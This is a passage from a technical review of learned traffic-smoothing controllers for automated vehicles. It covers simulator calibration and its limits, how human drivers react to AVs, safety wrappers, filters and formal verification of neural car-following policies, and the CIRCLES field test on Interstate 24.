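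Jang and colleagues' claim that their simulator needs no calibration holds for the road and the traffic ahead, which come from the recording, but not for the 24 drivers behind the AV, who follow constants that the team chose. These drivers account for 24 of the 25 equal parts of the fuel term in the reward. With the chosen constants, each driver enlarges a small wave by just under 1 percent at 10 metres per second, so a speed swing of 1 metre per second behind the AV grows to about 1.26 metres per second at the last car. If real drivers enlarged it by 2 percent each, it would grow to 1.6, and if they passed it on unchanged, it would stay at 1. The simulated benefit of damping the wave therefore depends on the constants.

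Jang and colleagues also call the sim-to-real gap "minimal". They base this on an earlier trial with four AVs on Interstate 24, after which the team used the simulator to replay the drives of the AVs and the cars ahead of them. Such a replay can show that the real AV responded to its leader much as the simulated one did, but not that the people behind the AV drove like the IDM.

### What a single lane and a fixed recording leave out

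The recorded leader can't react to the AV, but this matters little in a single lane. The absence of smoothing AVs from the recorded traffic matters more, because once several percent of cars run the policy, many AVs will drive behind traffic that another AV has already smoothed. The team evaluated its policies in lines with several AVs but trained them with only one.

Lane changes are harder to represent. The team added a data-based model that puts cars into the lane or takes them out, and used it to check that the policies could cope. But the simulator has no neighbouring lanes, so it can't show where those cars come from or how a long gap affects the next lane.

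Cut-ins could slow real traffic in a way that a simulation without lane changes leaves out. With the CIRCLES constants, a car and its normal gap take up 19.4 metres at 10 metres per second. If a car cuts in and stays, and the AV restores its gap, the AV and everyone behind it end up 19.4 metres further back. By this rough calculation, one such car per minute slows the lane behind the AV by 0.32 metres per second, or about 3 percent.

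The line of cars in training is also too short to show jams that the AV itself might start. If the AV slows by 1 metre per second to build up a gap, and the dip in speed grows by just under 1 percent per car, it would take about 240 drivers, or 4.7 kilometres of traffic in one lane, for the dip to become a full stop. Training counts only the first 24 drivers. The 240 figure is only a guide, because real waves don't keep growing at the same rate as they get larger. On a real corridor, cars also join from ramps, and a queue may reach back past several of them.

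A simulation can add lanes and still use recorded traffic by surrounding a simulated test car with that traffic. In *Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA*, Richardson, Hasan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt one mile of Interstate 24 with four lanes in each direction. They used CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator. Within 150 metres of the test car, CARLA's rules drove all the vehicles. Beyond that, vehicles moved as the highway's cameras had recorded them, so the recordings determined the speed of the traffic ahead.

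The researchers compared two 30-second runs with the recordings. In light traffic, the simulated car moved much as real cars had. In the other run, a wave was passing through the carpool lane, and the simulated car only slowed down where the real car had almost stopped. This was because CARLA's drivers treated the carpool lane like any other and moved into the emptier lanes next to it. The simulated car also began the run at a standstill, because the simulator did not give it a starting speed. Even with real traffic on both sides, 300 metres of simulated drivers weakened the wave.

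### The calibration illusion

The usual alternative to replay is to simulate the whole corridor and calibrate the simulation. Doing this by hand takes between 180 and 4,500 hours for one stretch of freeway, according to an estimate cited in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore turned to algorithms that search for good settings automatically. Hickert and colleagues, including Cathy Wu, the lead author of *Flow*, argue that this automation is largely an illusion, because people still decide which settings the algorithm may change, within what limits, and what values the other settings take, and they rarely report these decisions.

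A microsimulation needs five sets of settings:

- traffic demand, meaning how many cars enter at each point and where they leave
- the constants of the car-following model
- the rules for changing lanes
- settings of the program itself, such as the length of a time step and how long traffic builds up before measurement starts
- differences between drivers and between vehicles

Most studies calibrate one or two of these sets, so errors in one set can hide errors in another. If a simulated road has too little congestion, a researcher can add cars or make the drivers more aggressive. Either change may make the simulated vehicle counts match the real ones, but an AV would have a different effect in each case.

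Hickert and colleagues built a benchmark called AutoTune to compare methods fairly. Each method is defined entirely by its code, with no tuning by hand outside it. The main data come from the Interstate 24 cameras, which tracked nearly every vehicle, about 600,000, on 6.75 kilometres of road in both directions. They cover ten weekday mornings from 21 November to 2 December 2022, the two weeks after the CIRCLES road test. Roadside radar logs were not available for those mornings, so the researchers used the camera data to calculate what the radar stations would have measured.

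AutoTune uses three road networks. The small one is a 1.3-kilometre road with an on-ramp, carrying 400 vehicles over eight minutes. The medium one is three miles of Interstate 24 in one direction, and the large one is the whole section covered by cameras, in both directions. On the small network, the "real" traffic was itself simulated, so an exact match was possible in principle.

The researchers tested five methods. The table gives their errors on the small network, and lower is better in every column.

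| Method | What it adjusts | Vehicle counts | Time between cars | Speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO's default settings | demand only | 5.1 | 30.7 | 39.8% |
| Bayesian fit | IDM constants, from the paths of single cars | 5.9 | 27.8 | 32.9% |
| Genetic algorithm, which recombines the best settings found so far | all five sets | 4.4 | 23.4 | 9.6% |
| SPSA, which changes all settings at random and moves towards lower error | all five sets | 3.6 | 23.5 | 18.1% |
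| Simulation-in-the-loop search | car-following and lane changes | 3.7 | 18.1 | 5.2% |

The best calibration method depends on the measure. SPSA, which the researchers tuned to match vehicle counts, matched them best, but its speed error was three and a half times that of the simulation-in-the-loop search. The Bayesian method, which fits how individual people follow the car ahead, matched the counts worse than the default settings did, so modeling individual drivers realistically doesn't guarantee realistic traffic.

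Hickert and colleagues conclude that methods adjusting more sets of settings do better. The table only partly supports this, since the search method with the lowest errors in two of the three columns adjusts just two sets. That method may have had an advantage, because it comes from the same earlier study as the small network.

The working paper gives error figures only for the small network. For the larger ones it shows maps of speed over time and distance, where the match between simulated and real traffic gets worse as the road, the traffic and the duration grow. On the full corridor, the simulated stop-and-go waves disappeared even with the best method. The genetic algorithm reproduced a morning of steady congestion reasonably well but failed on a morning with waves.

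The fit was also fragile in two further tests. A 10 percent change in settings that studies usually leave out of calibration, such as the time step, could more than double the speed error. When the researchers added 5 percent random error to the sensor data, the match worsened quickly, even on the small network.

By default, simulated drivers in SUMO react once per time step, so a longer step slows their reactions and makes traffic waves grow faster.

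The evidence is strong that published calibration methods are incomplete and that automatic ones can't yet reproduce traffic waves on this highway. The evidence is weaker on how much hidden tuning contributed to the good fits reported in earlier studies, because AutoTune has no baseline in which an expert tunes the simulator by hand.

### What this means for policies trained in such simulators

If the calibrated traffic contains no waves, researchers have to create them. The Interstate 210 study did this with a low speed limit at the end of the road, and CIRCLES did it with wave-prone drivers. The size of the policy's gain then depends on the waves they created.

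Results from different studies are also hard to compare. The roundabout simulation used 1-second time steps and CIRCLES used 0.1-second steps. Even with identical IDM constants, simulated drivers would behave differently in the two, because those in the roundabout simulation hold each acceleration ten times as long.

A simulator can also match the measured traffic and still predict the wrong response to an AV. In the ring-road example with two acceleration limits, both groups of drivers keep the same gaps in steady traffic and so produce the same counts and speeds, but a smoothing policy would help only one group.

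The best protection is to repeat the evaluation with other plausible settings, as Yan and colleagues did for their bottleneck rule. Repeating it with different time steps takes almost no extra work and would show whether a gain depends on how quickly the simulated drivers react.

### How people drive around automated cars

Most simulated drivers follow an AV the same way they follow a person. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) dropped this assumption and fitted the IDM separately to recorded cases of a person behind a person, a person behind an AV, an AV behind a person, and an AV behind an AV. They argue that many studies take the model constants for people and for AVs from different roads or data sets, so a difference between the two may come from the data instead of the vehicles.

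In simulations with the fitted constants, AVs lowered the flow at low speeds and raised it at medium and high speeds. In most conditions, AVs amplified slow disturbances more than human drivers did. When several drove in a row, the amplification added up, and waves of slow traffic persisted. Nobody had trained these AVs to smooth traffic, so the result isn't evidence against the policies in this field. But simulations that give all the other cars human drivers leave out AVs like these, which are becoming more common and may make waves worse.

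Drivers may also react to an AV they aren't following. Zhang, Chung and Talebpour (2026) tested this in *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy*, using 50 recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo in which one driver was following another when an AV came into view within 20 metres. For each recording, they built a comparison driver from a weighted mix of up to 300 similar recordings without an AV, matching the real driver's behaviour until the AV appeared.

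Afterwards, the real drivers differed from the comparison. The average gap in how much their following distance varied was 6.5, about five times the gap in a placebo test, which shows how large a gap to expect by chance. For the shortest time to collision, the average gap was 2.3, about twice the placebo value. The researchers had expected people to drive more carefully near an AV, but these averages measure only the size of the change, so they can't show whether driving became more careful or riskier. With 50 cases, the result justifies further study but is not enough to set a simulator's constants.

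Crash records give a clearer picture of the risk of rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the Waymo cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often than cars with human drivers, and they ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often. To make the comparison, the researchers had to judge from written reports which Waymo incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

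The figures are no evidence that people drive carelessly around driverless cars and so crash into them more often. But the crash rate could also be low because the driverless cars brake early and gently, even if the people behind them follow closely.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to wave smoothing. The CIRCLES cars were Nissan Rogues with extra electronics under the hood, which are harder to recognize than a Waymo car, so drivers around them would respond mainly to their speed and gap. None of the three studies measured how often people cut into an unusually long gap, or how closely they follow the car that leaves it. Lyu and colleagues left lane changes out of their analysis.

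### Adding noise, tested on a model roundabout

Researchers can make a policy less sensitive to a simulator's inaccuracies by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomization. Wu and colleagues varied the length of the ring, and Vinitsky and colleagues varied the penetration rate, so that the policy could not rely on one value. A simpler version adds random errors to the policy's observations and commands.

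The roundabout study tested the transfer from simulation to physical vehicles. The University of Delaware runs a 1:25-scale model city where cameras track small robotic cars to within a millimetre. Four cars approached a roundabout from the west and three from the north, and an AV running a learned policy led each group. In simulation, the western AV had learned to slow down so that the northern group could merge first.

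The researchers trained one policy with exact data and another with random errors. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second for speeds, about 44 metres for the AVs' positions and gaps, and 0.1 metres per second squared for commands. The researchers then ran both policies in the model city without further training.

| | Average time | Longest time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
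| No learned control | 15.7 s | 24.0 s | 0.26 m/s |
| Trained without errors | 15.7 s | 20.6 s | 0.22 m/s |
| Trained with errors | 14.8 s | 18.7 s | 0.23 m/s |

The policy trained without errors sometimes caused collisions and pile-ups, and it often timed the merge badly, so that the northern cars split the western group. The policy trained with errors behaved in every trial as it had in simulation. The researchers suggest that it had learned not to rely on its commands being carried out exactly, so it could handle the delay and friction of real motors as one more error. Large errors in the gaps also trained it to drive cautiously.

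The difference in behaviour is more convincing than the times. The table compares three trials of each policy with a single trial without learned control, and the cars lined up in the same order in every trial. Average speed fell although the cars finished sooner on the same routes, which suggests differences this small may not mean much. The researchers also didn't test errors in observations and errors in commands separately, so it is unclear which helped.

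The study tests transfer from simulation only for the AV. The other model cars followed the IDM, as they did in training, so no human reactions could affect the result. Adding noise to an IDM driver's acceleration makes the driver less steady, but it cannot make the driver change lanes out of impatience.

### Training on recorded disturbances

Recorded driving data can make simulated traffic uneven in a more realistic way than random noise. Noise that changes at every step mostly cancels out, but a person who brakes tends to keep braking for several seconds. CIRCLES used recordings for the car ahead of the AV. In *EnduRL*, Poudel and colleagues also gave recorded accelerations to the simulated drivers around the AV.

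Their policy far outperformed an earlier learned one in that rougher traffic, which suggests that a policy should be exposed to realistic disturbances before anyone relies on it. But the comparison was simulated, and the new policy had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the kind of disturbance they used to test it.

A recorded disturbance also stays the same whatever the AV does. Real drivers may brake less often behind a car that drives steadily, or more often if others keep cutting in ahead of them. Training on recordings can prepare a policy for the traffic waves that human drivers cause today, but not for how people will drive around AVs.

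### Drivers learned from data

Researchers can also replace the driver formula with a model learned from recordings. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reviews such methods. It says that rules like the IDM capture important patterns in traffic as a whole but struggle to reproduce how much individual drivers vary. In behaviour cloning, the simplest learned method, a neural network learns to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation. Training minimizes the average difference between predicted and actual commands.

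Such a model can have low prediction error and still be a poor simulated driver, because small errors can build up over a long run. The CIRCLES team used DAgger to correct this problem in its copied controller. Many of the large data sets also consist of short clips. Hickert and colleagues point out that a leading benchmark for simulated drivers uses scenes of 9 to 20 seconds, at most half as long as the 40-second wave in the earlier example.

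Lyu and colleagues kept the IDM but used a learned model to set each driver's constants according to the current traffic and whether the car ahead is an AV. The simulated drivers reproduced the spread of behaviour in the recordings, including in longer runs. A policy trained among them would meet a realistic range of drivers instead of 24 identical ones.

The hardest thing for any of these models to do is predict how people respond to something new. Rahmani and colleagues call this "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the problems that earlier surveys left out. This matters especially here because a smoothing policy does things that human drivers rarely do, such as holding a gap of 100 metres in slow traffic. A model trained on ordinary driving has few examples of people behind such a car, so it has to extrapolate. If its predictions happen to be favourable to the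 policy, training steers the policy towards those situations.

Recordings of people driving near smoothing AVs would help, and the CIRCLES road test produced some. Cameras above Interstate 24 tracked the AVs and the vehicles around them that week, and about 1 percent of the 1.3 billion data points belong to the AVs. But the tracking often lost a car and picked it up again as a new one, so the average track lasts only 18 seconds. Researchers would have to join many of these tracks to see how one person drives behind an AV through a whole wave.

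## What keeps a learned controller safe?

Three things can keep a car driven by a learned controller from hitting another car. The network may have learned to keep its distance. Hand-written rules, called a safety wrapper, may override the network when the car gets too close to another. Or a proof may show that the network and the rules together cannot cause a collision under certain assumptions. A run without crashes does not by itself show which of the three was responsible.

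Policies that rely on learning alone are safest on the roads where they trained. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained ten policies to drive automated cars through either a roundabout or an intersection. The reward penalized any command after which the cars could no longer brake in time. Without added rules, the cars hit another car or the edge of the lane 0.05 times per kilometre on the road where their policy had trained, and 0.59 times per kilometre on the other road.

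### The CIRCLES override rules

The CIRCLES controller that outputs accelerations had a wrapper with two rules. The first rule brakes, and it depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the car is closing it. Jang and colleagues pad the car's own speed before they calculate the closing speed c:

c = v·(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead

time to collision = s / c, or infinite if c is zero or less

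Whatever the network commands, the AV brakes at 3 metres per second squared when the time to collision with the car ahead is 6 seconds or less. The time to collision is the gap between the two cars divided by the closing speed, which is the AV's speed minus the speed of the car ahead.

The second rule makes the AV accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared when the gap reaches 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. It is meant to keep the AV from holding up traffic, and the braking rule takes priority over it.

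The padding matters most when both cars drive at the same speed. At 30 metres per second each, the true closing speed is zero, so the unpadded time to collision is infinite and the rule would allow even a 1-metre gap. With padding, c is 34 + 1 − 30 = 5, and the rule brakes at any gap up to 30 metres, which is one second of travel. The team chose the numbers to get roughly this result. The added 1 in the formula keeps some margin when the cars have almost stopped.

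| AV's speed | Speed of car ahead | Rule brakes below this gap, without padding | With padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 0 m | 14 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 0 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 60 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 180 m | 210 m |

The reward penalizes the policy for triggering the safety rules, which keeps it from relying on them. If the policy relied on the rules, each intervention would brake the AV suddenly at 3 metres per second squared. The drivers behind would have to brake too, and the AV would start waves instead of absorbing them. Xu and colleagues also point out that when a rule replaces many different commands with the same one, the training algorithm can't determine which of those commands was better.

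The braking rule does not guarantee that the AV avoids a collision. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the car ahead makes an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. The AV starts braking at once, but only at 3 metres per second squared. After 3.5 seconds it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 17 metres per second. From the same starting point, the rule prevents a collision only if the car ahead brakes to a stop at no more than about 3.75 metres per second squared. Jang and colleagues used the rule in simulation to improve training, and for the road they point to the car's other existing protections.

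### What the network could change on the road

The version that drove on Interstate 24 had much less control over the car. It could change only the speed and gap settings of the car's stock ACC, and a trained driver sat at the wheel. After feedback from drivers, the team also limited the speed setting to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the last second. A second limit then kept it between 20 and 73 miles per hour.

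At 40 miles per hour, for example, the network could choose any speed setting from 25 to 45. Below 15 miles per hour, the upper limit was less than 20, so the second limit raised the setting to 20 whatever the network's output. In the slowest part of a wave, the network could therefore affect only the gap setting.

Even a very bad network could hardly have driven one of these cars into the car ahead, because the adaptive cruise control (ACC) would still have followed at one of its three time gaps if the network had chosen the highest speed setting allowed. On the first day of the test, a fault made the speed setting on the experimental cars default to 59 miles per hour when they came to a full stop. An ACC doesn't accelerate to such a setting when there is a car close ahead.

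A speed setting that is too low is harder to guard against. The limits change with the car's speed, so a long series of low outputs could slow a car from 70 miles per hour to 20 on a clear road. Traffic behind could then hit the car, and the main protection against this was the driver.

Most of the safety in the test therefore came from the ACC, the limits and the drivers. The network did not receive the distance to the car ahead, so it could not have learned to keep a safe distance. If the team had replaced it with a random number generator and kept the same limits, the cars would have driven badly but probably still kept their distance. This is a sensible way to put an untested network on a public road, but the test provides little evidence about whether the network would be safe if it controlled the acceleration directly.

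### Crashes that a simulator prevents

Simulators have safety wrappers too, and a researcher may not notice that one is on. *TraCI SpeedMode* (2018), a blog post that quotes SUMO's documentation, explains that SUMO by default stops a learned policy from driving a car faster than the speed its car-following model calculates as safe. SUMO also makes the car obey right of way and brake hard for red lights. Researchers have to switch these checks off to allow collisions.

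With the safety checks on, a policy that commands full acceleration towards the car ahead still follows it at a safe distance. The policy never learns to avoid that command, and the researchers record zero collisions. If they move the same network to a car without the checks, the car carries out the first dangerous command.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a policy trained with SUMO's safety mechanisms off for the learned car and on for all the others. It drove faster than SUMO's own driver model but collided in 2 to 4 percent of scenarios. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) added hand-written safety rules. With them, the policy had no collisions and was still about 2 to 3 percent faster than SUMO's driver model when the slow traffic moved at 18 metres per second. *PeRP* (2023),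 a study of a system that advises drivers, set SUMO's minimum gap for the controlled car to zero, so the policy had to learn to avoid collisions itself.

The crash count can also be wrong when crashes do happen. According to its documentation, SUMO checks for collisions between cars inside an intersection only if the user turns that check on, and never at intersections of the type "unregulated". After a collision, SUMO by default moves the following car to the next stretch of road, where it drives on. SUMO can also overcount, because its default threshold can register a collision before the bumpers touch.

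These settings matter for the most direct study of collisions in mixed autonomy, Fan's (2025) *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which simulated a network of 14 intersections in SUMO. Some intersections had fixed-time signals. At the others, AVs chose to go or stop once they were within 30 metres of the intersection, and outside that zone they followed the IDM like the simulated human drivers. Each result covers 100 runs of 1,000 seconds. The collision rate is the share of vehicles involved in at least one collision.

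| AVs | 12 intersections without signals, 2 with | Same, 25% fewer vehicles | 4 without signals, 10 with | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58% | 1.06% | 3.14% | 6.89% |
| 40% | 0.67% | 0.82% | 3.39% | 4.43% |
| 60% | 0.88% | 0.12% | 2.48% | 3.92% |
| 80% | 0.60% | 0.16% | 1.06% | 2.82% |

Collisions became rarer as the share of AVs rose and as AVs replaced signals at more intersections. Having fewer vehicles usually reduced collisions too. Replacing all left turns with straight crossings also reduced them in most layouts, but with ten unsignalized intersections it raised the collision rate at every share of AVs. Fan concludes that intersections controlled by AVs are much safer than those with traffic signals.

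The numbers do not support that conclusion. The paper doesn't define its baseline or state which of SUMO's checks were on. If SUMO treated the intersections without signals as unregulated, it registered no collisions inside them, and a network with more of them would look safer for that reason alone. The result is also odd because signals separate crossing traffic and SUMO's cars brake for red lights by default.

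The collision rates are also far higher than on any real network. With 7,897 vehicles, even 0.6 percent means about 47 vehicles in collisions within 17 minutes, or about 170 an hour across 14 intersections.

The reward as printed also has a sign error. It multiplies a negative collision term by a negative weight, which would reward the AVs for crashing. This is probably a misprint, since it would otherwise be hard to keep collisions below 1 percent. But even with a working penalty, the AVs still collided, because a penalty discourages collisions without ruling them out.

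### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the network's command as little as possible, and only when it has to. The CIRCLES braking rule, by contrast, jumps from the network's command straight to braking at 3 metres per second squared. The most common filters use a control barrier function, a number B that is zero or more when the situation is safe. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard condition, which in its simplest form is

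dB/dt ≥ −κ·B

The constant κ sets a limit on how fast the margin can shrink. The limit gets lower as the margin gets smaller, so the margin never falls below zero.

For a car that should keep a time gap of at least one second, B can be the gap minus one second of travel, s − v. The gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, and v changes at the rate of the car's acceleration a. The condition then becomes

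a ≤ v_lead − v + κ·(s − v)

Suppose κ is 0.2 and the AV drives at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car doing 18. The largest allowed acceleration is −2 + 0.2 × 10 = 0. The filter therefore reduces a network command of 1 to 0 and leaves a command of −0.5 unchanged.

Yang and colleagues built two such conditions into a learned controller for mixed traffic on a road with several traffic lights. One keeps the AV from hitting the car ahead, and the other keeps it from running a red light. The filter is part of the network during training, so the network learns with the corrections in place. They report safer driving and lower energy use for the whole line of cars than with earlier methods. In their test, they assumed that human drivers follow the IDM, that nobody changes lanes, and that each car carries out its commands automatically.

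The guarantee can fail because a car's braking is limited. If the car ahead in the example has slowed to 12 metres per second and the gap is 21 metres, the condition requires braking at 7.8 metres per second squared. A car that can brake at only 6 has no allowed command left. The filter let the car get into this situation because it checks only the next moment.

Xu and colleagues use a filter that looks further ahead. It allows a command only if it predicts that all the cars could then brake to a standstill along their routes without touching each other or leaving their lanes. Braking to a standstill therefore always remains a safe choice, so the filter always has a command it can allow.

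The new filter was tested on ten deliberately unsafe policies, each on the roundabout and the intersection, for a total of 60 one-minute runs. Without a filter, the policies had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Five filters that looked only one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22. With the new filter, there were no collisions and its guarantee held throughout. An older filter that also predicts braking had no collisions either, but in 14 of the 60 runs it reached situations that its guarantee did not cover.

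The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The cars move exactly as the mathematical model predicts, and safety holds at the instants when the filter runs, ten times a second.
- The cars start in a situation from which they can still avoid a collision, and so does any car that joins later.
- Every car is automated, cooperates, and shares its position and route without delay.

The third assumption excludes mixed autonomy. The proof relies on both cars in each pair to keep a safe distance, but a human driver runs no filter and broadcasts no route. An AV next to a human driver would have to keep that distance by itself and allow for the worst the driver might do, so it would need longer gaps. Xu and colleagues leave human drivers to future work.

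The safer driving was also less smooth and comfortable. In a final test, filtered AVs replaced 1,264 recorded vehicles at a German roundabout. The median trip took 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0, and there were no collisions over 115 kilometres. But jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high as with the human drivers.

The filter also does not account for right of way. The AVs entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 1.4 seconds away, while human drivers did so half the time at 3.9 seconds. In one case, the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. An AV that forced its way onto a busy highway like this could start a stop-and-go wave without violating its safety guarantee.

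Safety measures can also slow traffic. With the most cautious filter setting, 15 percent fewer cars per second reached their exits than with the best setting. During training, policies with the safety reward drove at about 40 percent of the speed limit, compared with about 50 percent for policies with other rewards.

### Proofs about a neural car-following policy

Verification checks mathematically whether a controller can ever cause a collision, where a test can check only the situations it happens to include. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) did this for a neural network that follows another car in a single lane. They first used a theorem prover to show which accelerations are safe for a trip of any length. A car that holds its speed is safe if

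s > v·T + v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

Here T is the longest time between two of the car's decisions, b is the braking the car can always deliver, and b_lead is the hardest braking of the car ahead. The right side is the distance the car travels before it reacts, plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car ahead.

If both cars drive at 30 metres per second and brake equally hard, a car that reacts within one second needs a gap of 30 metres, the same as in the CIRCLES rule. But if the AV can count on only 3 metres per second squared and the car ahead can brake at 8, the AV needs 97 metres even if it reacts within 0.1 seconds. At that gap, a lane carries about 1,060 cars per hour, compared with almost 3,100 at 30 metres. The assumed braking rates therefore determine how much the safety guarantee reduces road capacity.

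Prebet and colleagues then trained a network in a popular driving simulator, where it drove without crashing. When they tested it behind a car that made an emergency stop, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. They added the proved condition in two ways. A monitor replaced any unsafe command with a safe one, and a shield made the network choose its preferred command from the safe ones. Neither version crashed in the 1,000 emergency runs. The shield also scored as well as the best controller in both ordinary and emergency traffic, so in this test the protection barely reduced performance.

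The researchers also searched for every situation in which the unprotected network would break the condition. The search took 3.6 hours and led to 538 simulated crashes behind an ordinary IDM car and 3,593 behind one that braked hard. The network could have avoided the 538 crashes behind the ordinary car by braking.

A second network, this time trained with many emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. That result is compatible with a crash probability of up to about 0.3 percent. The search then found 4,852 crash cases in ordinary traffic and 8,713 in emergency traffic. These counts are not crash rates, because the search targets bad situations, but they show that a test with no crashes can miss many crash cases.

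The proof assumes exact measurements and a single lane, so nobody cuts in. It also treats a car ahead and a car behind as separate cases, where the safe response is to brake for the first and accelerate for the second. An AV in dense traffic has both at once, and no response is safe if the car ahead brakes hard while the driver behind isn't looking.

A proof also covers only the system it describes. In the simulator's default version, the "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. If a car was driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, the command would lower the target to 15 and the car would still speed up. The proof applied only after the researchers changed this.

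The time needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its size, which is partly why the second network had just two layers of 16 units. Many checks also cover only a short time. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) describes a common test case, an ACC controlled by a neural network, in which the check covers five seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The AV starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, about 80 to 100 metres behind a car whose command is fixed in advance.

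### Events that training seldom meets

Emergency stops were missing from the first network's training because IDM cars hardly ever make them in ordinary traffic. Training on the ring road in Flow covered about a week of driving, so an event that happens once in a year of non-stop driving would appear in about one in fifty such runs.

Even when rare events occur, they barely affect the average reward that training maximizes. Suppose that following more closely adds 0.01 to the reward at each step but causes a crash once in a million steps, with a penalty of 1,000. The crashes lower the average reward by only 0.001 per step, a tenth of the gain, so training favors the closer gap. A large enough penalty would reverse this, but training would still have to include enough crashes for the algorithm to learn from them.

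In training, Prebet and colleagues gave cars a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at every decision. Judging by the 1,000 clean runs, this worked for the kind of stop they added, but thousands of crash cases remained from other starting positions and speeds. A policy trained on such frequent emergencies will also smooth waves less well, because it will brake for many slowdowns it should absorb.

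Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, give the policy predictions to help it handle sudden cut-ins and emergency stops. A second network generates several possible paths for the car ahead, based on the surrounding drivers' apparent intentions, and physical limits guide the policy towards safe choices while it explores. In simulations calibrated to recorded traffic, the method was safer and smoother than conventional ones. But the second network, like other driver models learned from recordings, will seldom predict a manoeuvre that the recordings don't contain.

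Hand-written rules have an advantage here because they work the same way whether they apply every minute or once in ten years. But they cover only the situations their designers thought of. The CIRCLES braking rule considers only the car directly ahead in the same lane, so it does not react to a car in the next lane that is about to cut in, or to a driver behind who is following too closely to stop.

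## What happened when learned controllers drove on a real highway?

In November 2022, about 100 cars drove under a learned controller on Interstate 24 for three mornings. Traffic close behind them was slower and steadier than traffic further back, and it burned less fuel per second. Either smoothing or the cars' uneven spread through the traffic would produce that pattern, and the test had no comparison period to separate the two explanations.

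The CIRCLES team had first tried its acceleration controller in four cars on the same highway. Jang and colleagues report energy savings of about 11 percent in simulation, with the largest effect at low speeds, where waves are more likely. Four cars among the thousands in a rush hour would change total fuel use too little to measure. The drives were more useful for checking the simulator, and when the team replayed them in it, energy efficiency again improved.

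### From the trained network to the steering-wheel buttons

The team needed several pieces of software and hardware to get the later, ACC-based network from the training computer into a rented-looking family car that had to go back to its manufacturer afterwards. Lee and colleagues describe the hardware and Jang and colleagues the software:

1. Training produced a network in PyTorch, a programming library. The team exported it to ONNX, a standard file format that other programs can run.
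2. A Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, ran the file in each car. It used the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between separate programs.
3. The computer read the car's speed and ACC settings from the car's internal network, took its position from a GPS receiver, and fetched target speeds from the planner's server through a mobile hotspot.
4. A custom circuit board turned the network's output into button presses.

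The last step was necessary because the Nissan Rogue, which made up nearly all of the fleet, does not accept driving commands that outsiders insert into its internal network. The board imitated the ACC buttons on the steering wheel by applying an electrical resistance. One press changes the speed setting by 1 mile per hour, and holding the button changes it in steps of 5. Another button cycles through the three gap settings. If the neural network's output required changing both speed and gap, the computer changed the gap first.

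This makes the car respond more slowly than the simulated car. To lower the setting from 60 to 40, the board has to hold a button through four steps, and the ACC then controls how quickly the car slows. Slow ACC response was one of the first faults the team recorded.

Before the test, the team compared the outputs of the original and converted networks on the same inputs. This check can catch errors in the conversion but not in the inputs, where most of the faults occurred during the test week.

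### Five mornings in November

Of the 702 people who answered the team's announcement for drivers, 308 passed the checks and 170 attended the training session, enough to keep 100 cars on the road with breaks. The drivers followed two overlapping loops of roughly 7 miles each way. The team assigned two thirds of the cars to lanes 2 or 3 and the rest to lane 4. The first cars left at 6 a.m. so that all the cars would be out by 7:30.

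The organizers considered a single loop for everyone but dropped the idea. So many cars leaving at the same exit could have backed traffic up onto the highway, which would have worked against the experiment's aim of reducing congestion.

The learned controller worked only westbound, the direction of the morning rush towards Nashville. The table follows the schedule that Jang and colleagues give.

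| Day | Most of the fleet | Small trial group | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | more than 80 cars on stock ACC | 5 with the learned controller | slow ACC response; planner sent default values or nothing; unreliable direction detection; speed setting jumped to 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday 15 | none, because of bad weather | 8 with the learned controller | none listed |
| Wednesday 16 | more than 80 with the learned controller | 10 with the learned controller in both directions | some eastbound places counted as westbound; planner offline for about 10 minutes |
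| Thursday 17 | more than 80 with the learned controller | 10 with a fix for the server fault | planner slow or silent |
| Friday 18 | 100 with the learned controller | none | none listed |

Lee and colleagues put the number of cars with the learned controller at 97. Some Toyotas in the fleet ran a different one.

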